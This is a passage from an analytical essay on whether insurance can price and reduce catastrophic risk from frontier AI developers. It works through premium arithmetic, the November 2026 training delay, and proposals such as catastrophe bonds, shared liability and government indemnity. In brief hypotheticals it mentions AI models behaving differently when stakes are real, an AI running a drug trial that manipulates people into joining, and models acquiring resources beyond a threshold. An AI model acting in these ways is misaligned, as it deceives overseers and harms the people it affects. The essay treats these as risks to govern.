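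Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers were covering some types of AI risk and excluding others. Because they relied largely on insurers' public statements, they treat their count of covered risks as an upper limit. They consider the risk of correlated losses among companies that depend on the same few models to be the only truly new problem.

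Insurers of companies that use AI can limit their exposure by excluding losses that start with the model's developer, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. This is sensible for the insurer, but the customer's premium then doesn't include the expected cost of the developer's mistakes, so insurance gives customers no reason to choose a safer developer.

The same gap appears in the standards that insurers might use. AIUC publishes one called AIUC-1, which requires companies to pass technical tests every quarter. It has detailed controls for businesses that build or use AI agents but none for the companies that supply the underlying models. Two other standards, one international and one from the US government, are broader, but they set no minimum test scores.

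The new market therefore largely leaves out the harms that worry experts most. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that, which would exclude a major biological attack or a loss of control. Some people in the industry think AIUC exaggerates the dangers of uninsured AI because it would profit from a bigger market. This interest is a good reason to discount the company's forecasts of demand, but it hardly explains why other insurers are adding AI exclusions to their policies.

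### Whether rough pricing would be good enough

Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers will fail with AI risk for the same reasons they failed with cyber risk, and will probably do worse. They accept that insurers may learn to price some AI risks, such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and fairly common. For most other risks, they expect insurers to have too little data and too few experts to inspect complicated systems. They also expect clients and brokers to push for easy applications, as happens in cyber insurance. Even an insurer that resisted this pressure wouldn't know which safeguards to reward, because experts agree on little beyond general ideas such as testing and audits. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report risks and incidents, as California began to do with a 2025 law.

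Trout replies that every new risk lacks data, and that AI is in one way easier to study than nuclear power was. A red team can attack a live AI system cheaply, whereas nobody can push a working reactor to failure to see what happens. This is a fair point about safeguards against misuse, but it is less persuasive about loss of control, where part of the worry is that a model will behave differently when the stakes are real.

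Trout also extends to AI the argument that even crude premiums restrain a risky activity, for example by rising with how widely a company deploys its models. But the overall level of premiums has to be roughly right. A cyber insurer that charges too little finds out from the next year's claims, whereas an insurer of AI catastrophes could charge $10 million when it should charge $1.2 billion and not find out for years. Trout's evidence that insurers can set the level without claims data comes mainly from nuclear premiums, which support that conclusion less well than Trout suggests.

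Conditions of coverage are a better answer to Schwarcz and Wolff. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that doesn't protect its models from theft or monitor what its agents do, as cyber insurers came to require multi-factor authentication. Experts might well agree on a short list of such requirements even if they disagree about how much each one reduces the risk. But the list could fall behind the technology, and developers might do only what it requires.

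Trout's ideal is a single specialist insurer that covers the few big developers for catastrophes only. It could afford its own engineers and wouldn't lose clients to a laxer competitor. It could also compare confidential test results from every developer, much as American Nuclear Insurers compares reactors, and this would help most with ranking the developers. However, it would have far fewer clients to compare than American Nuclear Insurers has, and no competitor whose price might reveal that its own was badly wrong.

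### The proposed underwriting system

The most detailed plan for pricing AI comes from Trout and colleagues. AIUC employees led the work, with co-authors from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. One works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that also supported Trout's earlier paper. The plan is therefore a fuller version of Trout's replies rather than independent support for them. Its pricing formula is

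$$\text{Premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is the chance of a failure each time the system is used, and exposure is how much the system is used. Of the next two terms, the first adjusts for the system's design and safeguards, and the second for the client's line of business. Accumulation is an extra charge for losses that could hit many clients at once.

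If a financial firm's AI agent handles two million tasks a year, fails in 1 of every 100,000 and costs the firm $5,000 per failure, the expected annual loss is $100,000. If the insurer multiplies that by 1.5 for the sector and 1.25 for accumulation, and wants a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $208,000. A 20% discount for good safeguards would save the firm about $42,000 a year.

This would improve on annual questionnaires because the insurer would get the probability from regular tests of the client's own system and measure use directly from the model supplier's computer records. The insurer would still have to judge how much to adjust the premium for safeguards. As precedents, Trout and colleagues cite cyber discounts of up to 25% and differences of up to about 40% in nuclear premiums. Forty percent is more than the 25% assumed earlier for a nuclear surcharge, but it comes to only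 $440,000 a year on the average premium for a one-reactor site.

The formula is much less useful for pricing a developer's catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe by running the AI system many times, and most of the premium would come from the accumulation charge, which Trout and colleagues describe as the most uncertain part. They designed the pricing system mainly for the many companies that build on or use other developers' models, and they treat catastrophes as the major exception.

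### Harms larger than any policy

Even if insurers could estimate the risk perfectly, premiums wouldn't reflect the worst harms, because insurers couldn't cover them in full. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. If a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $16 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $1.6 billion a year, but an insurer covering $20 billion would expect to pay only $2 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would reduce the expected harm by $800 million a year but lower an accurate premium by only $1 million.

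Some harms have no meaningful price. Insurance can't compensate people who have died, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might be no working courts to order payment.

Weil hopes that pricing the smaller harms will also reduce the larger ones, because tighter security, containment and monitoring help with both. Weil's example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to which weakened safeguards and failed containment contributed. The overlap between measures that prevent small harms and those that prevent large ones is probably large for loss of control. It is smaller for biological weapons. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens prevents hardly any ordinary claims, so an insurer that covered only ordinary claims would have little reason to reward it. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the extreme risks and would keep public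 oversight of them.

### Who should check safety claims

Several US proposals would give this work to independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot program with up to five. Supporters think these organizations would understand the technology better than a government agency and could update their standards faster.

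Weil objects that the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated, which gave them an incentive to rate generously. The government could revoke a lax verifier's license, but it would need enough expertise to recognize laxity, and the main argument for using verifiers is that the government lacks that expertise.

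Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and rely on insurers to vet them, because an insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay for the harm. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on many electrical products, began this way in 1894 with money from fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks the arrangement still works because people who buy an unsafe product risk being hurt by it themselves. An AI catastrophe, however, would mostly harm people who have no relationship with the developer.

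This argument is strong where claims are frequent, but where they are rare, an insurer faces some of the same temptations as the verifier. If it wins a client by overlooking a 1% annual risk, it will probably collect premiums for many years without a claim, and the managers who approved the policy may have left before one arrives. Pennsylvania's workers' compensation insurers gave overly generous discounts even though claims arrived every year. Weil recognizes the problem for the most extreme risks, where the insurer would go bankrupt and so has little more at stake than a paid auditor, and suggests making insurers publish their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones.

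AIUC both certifies and insures AI agents. Such a company has a reason to certify strictly only to the extent that it, or an insurer watching it closely, loses money when a certified system fails. Few people do this work. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that one of AIUC's founders had been METR's chief operating officer.

Insurers could hire specialist evaluators such as METR, who would then report to a company with money at risk rather than to the developer. The biggest gain might be in access to information. METR's reviewers in October saw what Anthropic chose to show them, whereas an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that wouldn't open its records, although a developer that can manage without the policy could still refuse.

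## Whether affordable premiums would change AI developers' decisions

AI developers have bought very little insurance compared with the harm they might cause. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to Dey's Reuters summary of the story, one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower, and all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in lawsuits. An executive at Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said insurers lacked the capacity to cover companies that build AI models.

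A year later, Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that the insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is and better evidence that insurers don't sell enough cover for one.

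Anthropic can absorb losses that would ruin most companies. Its insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026), but the settlement equals about eight days' revenue. The company took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026).

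### How large the premium would be

From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might cover catastrophic AI risks for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.5% or less. That estimate for AI risks is for limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, and Trout doubts insurers would willingly offer much more than $500 million. If one did sell a $2 billion policy at 10%, it would cost $200 million a year, or about 26 hours of Anthropic's revenue. A 25% safety discount, as large as the biggest cyber discounts Trout and colleagues cite, would save $50 million, or six and a half hours of revenue.

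Even that discount is probably too large. If an insurer held the whole $2 billion as capital, at 12 cents per dollar a year as in the cyber example, it would need $240 million a year before paying any claims. Insurers can use some of the same capital to back other policies, which may be why they quote less than that. But most of the price is probably still the cost of capital, which depends mainly on the policy's limit. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, expected claims are $20 million a year, and a safeguard that halved the risk would save the insurer $10 million. If the chance is 0.1%, it would save $1 million. The insurer could justify a $50 million discount only if the safeguard also made it confident enough to hold much less capital.

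The table compares other limits with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The first three rows use the 10% price. The last two include only expected claims, not expenses, profit or capital.

| Policy | Premium per year | Equivalent in revenue | Value of a 25% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million limit at 10% | $30 million | 4 hours | $7.5 million |
| $2 billion limit at 10% | $200 million | 26 hours | $50 million |
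| $20 billion limit at 10% | $2 billion | 11 days | $500 million |
| $1 trillion limit, 0.1% yearly risk | $1 billion | 5 days | $250 million |
| $1 trillion limit, 1% yearly risk | $10 billion | 54 days | $2.5 billion |

Any developer would take a $10 billion annual premium seriously. It would equal about 15% of Anthropic's revenue, and a safeguard that halved the risk would save the company $5 billion a year.

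No insurer sells such a policy, because none has the capital to back it. Trout puts the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which already backs their existing policies on homes, cars and factories. One developer's policy would use up nearly all of it. At 12 cents a year per dollar, $1 trillion of capital would cost $120 billion a year, about 1.8 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. A catastrophe that large would probably also lead to claims on insurers' other policies and lower the value of their investments just when they needed to sell. Premiums for AI catastrophes are therefore affordable only if coverage limits are low enough to leave most of the harm uninsured.

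### What a $50 million discount could buy

This discount would cover some useful precautions. For $50 million a year, a developer could hire 50 safety researchers at $1 million each, or pay outsiders to check regularly that its safeguards work.

A $50 million discount would cover little of the cost of anything that uses a lot of computing power. Anthropic is due to pay $69.8 billion for computing and infrastructure in the year to September 2027, so the discount would cover a little over six hours of that spending. Setting aside 5% of that capacity for safety research would take up about $3.5 billion worth. The discount is also small compared with even a modest safety budget. Anthropic's expenses were running at about $46 billion a year in the first nine months of 2026. If it spent 1% of that on safety, the budget would be about $460 million, or about nine times the discount.

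Delaying a release can cost even more. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%. At the third-quarter rate, each week of delay would cost $130 million in sales, and the discount would cover less than three days of lost sales. Anthropic would lose less in profit, because it wouldn't pay for the computing to serve those extra sales. But some customers might switch to rivals and never come back. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position.

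A premium of this size would also do little to bring about the limits Trout hopes for on how widely developers deploy their models. If Anthropic passed the whole $200 million on to its customers, its prices would rise by about 0.3%, and hardly anyone would use its models less.

### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic made a much more expensive safety decision in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay. In the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before going ahead. It particularly wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He says no safety incident prompted the decision.

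An insurer would welcome such a delay, since a stolen or misaligned model could lead to enormous claims. But a $50 million discount spread over six weeks is about $8 million a week, or 0.6% of Anthropic's weekly revenue. The discount alone would have justified the delay only if waiting cost the company less than $8 million a week. That cost depends largely on what competitors do in the meantime. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead, and Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

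So Anthropic chose to delay for other reasons, and a discount of this size probably wouldn't have been enough to persuade it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had earlier held back its first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. These are the company's own accounts, and a reputation for caution has commercial value. But they suggest that leaders' beliefs can matter much more than insurance premiums. Insurance has more room to improve safety at a developer whose leaders care less about it, but the discount there would have to outweigh nearly the whole cost of waiting.

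Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. If so, no insurer could offer a discount large enough to pay for the delay.

### Effects that don't depend on the size of the premium

Refusing coverage can have a much larger effect than raising its price if a third party requires the insurance. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of oil tankers. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have liability insurance. When those carrying Iranian oil lost access to it, they couldn't unload, and Iran's exports plummeted.

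AI developers don't need catastrophe insurance to sell their models, but Trout notes that business customers practically require them to have general liability and cyber insurance. If just 1% of Anthropic's revenue came from contracts that required insurance, losing its policies would put about $680 million a year at risk, more than three times the premium in the $2 billion example. This gives the insurers who sell these ordinary policies bargaining power, but they have little reason to use it to make developers prevent catastrophes, which their policies mostly exclude.

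Customers could also demand that developers carry catastrophe cover, but most have little reason to. A bank that uses an AI model to summarize documents gains almost nothing if the developer's models become less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon. It has more reason to care whether the developer could pay a large claim. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses with no upper limit. Anyone relying on one would want to know that the company could survive a disaster.

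Public safety ratings might influence developers through their investors. Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion before it went public. A bad rating that lowered a $1.5 trillion valuation by 0.1% would cost shareholders $1.5 billion, 30 times the discount. But investors may not react that way. Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and investors still bought the shares. A rating that ranked one developer below its rivals would at least give them new information. But investors might also care more about growth than about safety, and mark down a developer that seemed too cautious.

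An insurer can also get the attention of a company's board. If the price of a $2 billion policy rose from 6% to 10% of the limit, the extra $80 million would be a minor expense, but directors would probably ask what had gone wrong. They would find it hard to ignore a written warning that lawyers could use against them after an accident. For the same reason, they might prefer not to receive one, like the client who sent back an insurer's safety recommendations to keep them out of its files.

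This effect may be weaker at Anthropic than elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust run by people with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors. The trust exists partly to make sure the company weighs the public interest against profit. An insurer's report would probably have more effect at a company whose directors answer only to investors.

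The premium itself would be a significant expense for smaller developers. Trout puts the revenue of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, at about $100 million a year in mid-2025. At the 10% price, a policy with a $200 million limit would have cost Cohere $20 million, a fifth of its revenue, and a 25% discount would have paid for several engineers. Trout also thinks small developers are much more likely than large ones to be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe) in a $20 billion disaster. A high premium might persuade such a company to stop building advanced models, which would be good if it couldn't build them safely. But most of the companies with the most capable models could easily afford the premium.

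### Racing, captives and expected rescues

Trout concludes that competition distorts the biggest developers' decisions more than a lack of assets does. Many of their leaders believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first could shape humanity's future. Competition encourages developers to fix faults that customers notice, such as invented facts, but gives them little reason to prevent rare catastrophes. As evidence, Trout cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on how to control future superhuman systems.

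Trout guesses that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would act much as they do now even if the companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Trout uses this example to argue that a lack of assets isn't the main problem, but it also counts against relying on premiums. At 12% a year, tying up $20 billion would cost $2.4 billion, 12 times the premium for the $2 billion policy. If that cost wouldn't change the chief executives' decisions, the premium probably wouldn't either.

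The discount looks even smaller next to the value of being first. If a developer values being first at $100 billion, and a six-week delay would lower its chance of getting there first by one percentage point, the delay would cost it $1 billion in expected value, 20 times the discount.

Insurers don't share in that prize, so Trout expects them to insist on precautions that a racing developer would skip. This would be easiest if they set the same conditions for every competitor, so that no developer fell behind by complying. That might work among US companies, but it wouldn't stop Chinese developers from catching up. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

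Trout also hopes that insurers will correct overconfidence, because the developer willing to move fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. This doesn't describe Anthropic very well. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said this in support of a researcher who had resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing toward superintelligence. Ten percent over a decade is about 1% a year. If an insurer based its premium on a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, people with such views would think the insurer was overconfident.

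The largest developers could also avoid outside insurers by using a captive, an insurance company that the developer owns. Alphabet and Microsoft already have captives, and Dey reports that OpenAI has discussed setting one up. If Microsoft's captive gave it a $50 million discount on a $200 million premium for good safeguards, the group as a whole would be no richer. Like other self-insurance, a captive leaves a solvent company with good reason to be careful, but it provides no independent check on safety. If the captive bought reinsurance, the reinsurers might examine the developer's practices, though they would care only about the share of the risk they took on.

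Developers may also expect the government to rescue them after a catastrophe. Trout thinks this becomes more likely as officials see AI as essential to the economy and national security. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure by 2045, so its collapse would hurt many other companies. If the law made a developer buy insurance, it would have to pay the premium whether or not the government later rescued it. But the premium for a $2 billion policy would reflect very little of the harm that the government might end up paying for.

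But no developer can be sure of a rescue. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. A catastrophe might also turn the public against the whole industry. This happened to nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. A similar shutdown would cost AI developers far more than any premium an insurer could charge them. But one careless developer could cause it, and its competitors would bear much of the cost.

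## Proposals for compulsory, pooled and state-backed AI insurance

AI developers have little reason to buy catastrophe cover, nor do insurers have much reason to sell it, so most proposals to expand it rely on the law. The main proposals differ in who pays, who sets the price and how a developer could lower it.

| Proposal | Who must pay | Who sets the price | What would lower it | Who pays after a disaster |
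|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow insurance mandate | Leading developers | One specialist insurer | Good results in its tests and inspections | The insurer, up to a limit of at least $2 billion |
| Catastrophe bonds | Developers that issue them | Investors | A better score on a safety index | Investors, up to what they put in |
| Shared residual liability | All leading developers | A formula in the law | Less computing power, smaller models, lower revenue | The responsible developer, then its rivals |
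| Punitive damages | A developer that causes a near miss | Courts | Fewer near misses, or less alarming ones | Nobody extra, because the developer pays earlier |
| Government indemnity | Developers that train large models | A survey of experts | Lower estimates of risk from the experts | The government |
| Layered backstop | Developers | Insurers, for the first layer | Whatever those insurers reward | Insurers, then developers, then the government |

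### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout compares two ways of making AI companies buy liability insurance. A broad mandate would require many companies, including some that only use other developers' models, to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Trout expects insurers to compete by keeping prices low, then learn about the risk from ordinary claims. Insurers would exclude biological weapons and infrastructure failures if the law let them. The largest developers would comply by insuring themselves through subsidiaries, so the mandate would do little about the risks that most worry experts.

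Trout prefers a mandate that applies only to the few frontier developers. It would cover named catastrophes, with a limit of at least $2 billion, and insurers couldn't exclude the worst scenarios. Developers couldn't meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers they own themselves. Insurers would also need a high financial-strength rating, which should stop them from charging too little.

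Trout doubts that insurers would willingly offer much more than $500 million of coverage, so the government would have to help create a seller of larger policies. Under Trout's proposal, it would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they didn't. This is a compulsory pool in which insurance companies must share the risk. Trout expects the mutual to charge less, because it would return any surplus to its members, and to invest more in preventing losses. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), which Dattani wrote with Trout and another colleague, would also have the mutual enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research.

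If five developers formed a mutual and each paid $50 million a year, it would have only $250 million in its first year. If it could also demand ten times the annual premium from its members after a disaster, as the nuclear operators' mutual can, it would have $2.75 billion, enough for one $2 billion claim. But the developer that caused the disaster would bear only a fifth of the cost, so it would have less reason to be careful unless its own premium depended on its safety. The other members would have good reason to inspect it. Members might also struggle to pay, since an AI disaster could reduce all their revenues at once.

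### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes raising money for compensation from investors. A developer would set up a separate company that sells bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. The developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, which works like a premium. If no catastrophe happens before the bonds mature, investors get their money back. If one does, some or all of that money goes toward compensation instead.

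Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2% a year, and would want four to six times that amount on top for taking such an uncertain risk:

$$2\% + (4\text{ to }6) \times 2\% = 10\%\text{ to }14\%$$

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Part of each bond's coupon would depend on an independent index of the developer's safety practices. On a $100 million bond, the difference between a 10% and a 14% coupon is $4 million a year, or about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

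The public could also learn something about the risk from the yield. If investors demanded a higher yield from one developer than from another for bonds on the same terms, they would presumably think that developer more dangerous. Working out an absolute probability is much harder. A 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 2.4% if investors want an extra return of four times the expected loss, but 1.7% if they want six times. Nuclear premiums posed the same difficulty because they also included an unknown charge for uncertainty.

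Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might stay away because they couldn't judge the risk, or because a payout would probably coincide with a crash in AI shares. Trout and colleagues think the bonds wouldn't reveal the risk cheaply, because developers know so much more than investors that someone would still have to inspect the developers. They also note that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber coverage.

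If a court judgment triggered the payout, it would identify the responsible developer, but victims might wait years. A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to resources beyond a set threshold, would release money faster, but the payout might not match the harm, as happened with Malawi's drought policy. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two triggers, so that the event moves the money into escrow and a court then decides whether to release it.

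### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a leading AI developer can't pay all the damages it owes, the other leading developers must pay the rest. The proposal is based on state guaranty associations, which make insurers cover the claims of an insurer that fails.

Suppose a disaster costs $200 billion and the responsible developer can pay $80 billion. Its rivals owe the other $120 billion, and a rival with a 30% share of that pays $36 billion. If such a disaster has a 0.1% chance each year, the rival's expected cost is $36 million a year, and halving the chance would be worth $18 million a year to it. It might therefore share safety tools with a competitor or push for outside audits. Friedman proposes an antitrust exemption so that developers could agree on such measures without legal risk.

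Friedman would divide the bill among companies by riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue. These are easy to check, but they mostly measure the scale of a developer's work, so a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. A formula that rewarded care would need the evidence about safeguards that insurers lack.

Developers might also take more risks if they expected rivals to pay. Friedman would address this mainly by making the responsible company spend everything it can before rivals contribute, so that it has as much to lose as it does now. But Friedman worries that this could destroy a developer close to a safety breakthrough or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its technology. One alternative is for rivals to contribute earlier, through loans.

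### Damages for near misses

Weil also proposes a way to charge developers for the risk of disasters too large to insure. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some participants suffer severe side effects and sue. A court would award them ordinary compensation, then add punitive damages because a system that manipulates people might have caused something far worse.

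If a disaster would cost $H$ and near misses happen $k$ times as often, each near miss should carry damages of

$$\frac{H}{k}$$

If a disaster would cause $16 trillion in harm and there are 1,000 near misses per disaster, damages would be $16 billion per near miss. If the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, a near miss has about a 10% chance, so the developer's expected damages are $1.6 billion a year, equal to the full expected harm. In the earlier example, an insurer with a $20 billion limit would expect to pay only $2 million a year for the same disaster.

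If there were only ten near misses per disaster, though, each would have to cost $1.6 trillion, which no developer or insurer could pay. Weil accepts this limitation and suggests that governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do drugs, if near misses turn out to be rare.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Judges and juries would have to guess both $H$ and $k$. Developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in better safeguards. They would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, and nobody could sue over a near miss that caused no harm.

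### The government as insurer

In the same paper, Trout proposes a compulsory government program as an alternative. A developer would pay a fee for each large training run, and the government would promise to cover the developer's liability for uninsurable disasters. If an agency put the cost of a disaster at $1 trillion and experts estimated that a training run had a 0.1% chance of causing it, the fee would be $1 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk would cut the fee by $500 million.

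A government that charged AI developers a risk-based fee could give them a far stronger incentive to be safe than a private insurer could. Insurers must hold capital in advance, but a government can borrow or tax after a disaster, so nearly all of its fee could reflect the risk itself. The fee is effectively a tax on risk, and the government could even charge it for a risk of human extinction, for which it could never pay compensation.

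The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answers and their predictions of everyone else's. It pays more for answers that turn out more common than people predicted. In theory, people who expect most others to answer honestly earn the most by doing the same. The government could ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee, to reduce the temptation to lie. But the method rewards unexpected agreement, and experts can agree on a wrong estimate for something that has never happened.

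Some of the money would go to safety research that several developers want. Under the matching formula Trout recommends, the total for a project is the square of the sum of the contributions' square roots. A project would get $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if one developer gave the full $4 million. The formula therefore gives more matching money to research that could help the whole industry.

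CSIS proposes a federal backstop modeled on the nuclear insurance system. Private insurers would cover roughly the first $500 million in losses, an industry-funded pool would cover the next few tens of billions, and the government would pay the rest. CSIS recommends preparing the program now but waiting for better loss data before starting it.

As with nuclear insurance, insurers would have no reason to reward a safeguard that cut a disaster's cost from $100 billion to $50 billion, because only the government would save money. They would benefit from a safeguard that made the disaster less likely, because it would lower expected payouts in every layer of coverage.

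CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing if no disaster triggered it, but this ignores that developers might take less care if they could count on free protection. The government might rescue them anyway, though, and a formal program would at least let it ask for something in return. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, more transparency or a contribution to the cost. They would also like the government to give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of dangerous capabilities.

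The law would also have to define precisely which disasters it covers. Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya attack, and settled in 2024. CSIS therefore wants Congress to specify the type of failure, the minimum loss and the official who decides whether an event qualifies.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar plan that combines compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. The pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe. This could weaken safety incentives where insurers are best able to price risk, because careful developers would help pay for their rivals' ordinary mistakes.

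### Why all of this depends on liability law

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. Under US negligence law, victims must usually prove that a developer failed to take an established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil thinks a developer that did all the standard testing would probably escape liability if someone got around its safeguards and used the model to run a huge scam. Courts are unlikely to ask whether the developer should have released the model at all, just as they ask whether a driver was speeding but rarely whether the trip was worth the danger.

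Under negligence law, courts often judge a company by its industry's normal practice, so an insurer could charge a dangerous developer very little as long as the developer did what others did. Weil would apply strict liability to frontier AI, as the law already does to blasting with dynamite. Trout also prefers strict liability, partly because a single insurer might otherwise have reason to keep standards low. Research that raised the standard could expose all the insurer's other clients to lawsuits. This would be a problem for a developers' mutual, because its main attraction is that it would pay for such research.

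The other designs also depend on liability. Under Friedman's plan, rivals owe nothing until a court holds the first developer liable. Weil's punitive damages require a victim to sue and win. A bond that pays out only after a court judgment also requires a successful suit, and a backstop for liability claims applies only if developers owe the money. Trout's government fee depends on liability least, because developers would pay it before any harm occurred.

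Who is liable for harm caused by AI remains unclear. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. But few precedents establish how careful developers must be or how to divide responsibility between a developer and the company using its model. Victims in other countries face further disputes over which law applies. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reports that the European Union has revised its product liability rules but never adopted a separate directive on AI liability.

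### Bills, laws and developers' positions

The main US state laws on frontier AI don't require insurance. California, New York and Illinois have focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

Several bills would change what victims can win in court, some by protecting companies that pass a safety check. Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in August 2026, would license private verifiers. A company that passed would be presumed not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked. According to CSIS, a victim could overcome this presumption only with strong evidence of intentional misconduct, lying to the verifier or hiding a serious risk. A California bill would also give certified companies legal protection. Connecticut's new pilot program is milder and gives a successful verification some weight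 as evidence.

Such laws could make premiums a misleading measure of safety. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $10 million a year in claims against a developer, and the Ohio presumption would defeat 80% of those claims by value if the developer were verified. The insurer could then cut the developer's premium by $8 million even if verification prevented no accidents. The discount would look like a reward for safety, but it would come from compensation that victims no longer received.

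Other proposals would expand liability. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care. Their draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. In October, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for victims to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

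In a 2024 letter about a California bill, Anthropic said developers should share liability for an actual catastrophe if their safety plans fell short of best practices and this contributed materially to the harm. Weil objects that best practices may not be good enough, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Liability that applies only after a catastrophe is also useless if no working courts are left to enforce it.

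More recently, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI's ability to improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Insurance is not among them. Trout and colleagues' plan favors a developers' mutual, but its co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI did not commit their employers to it.

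### Objections and replies

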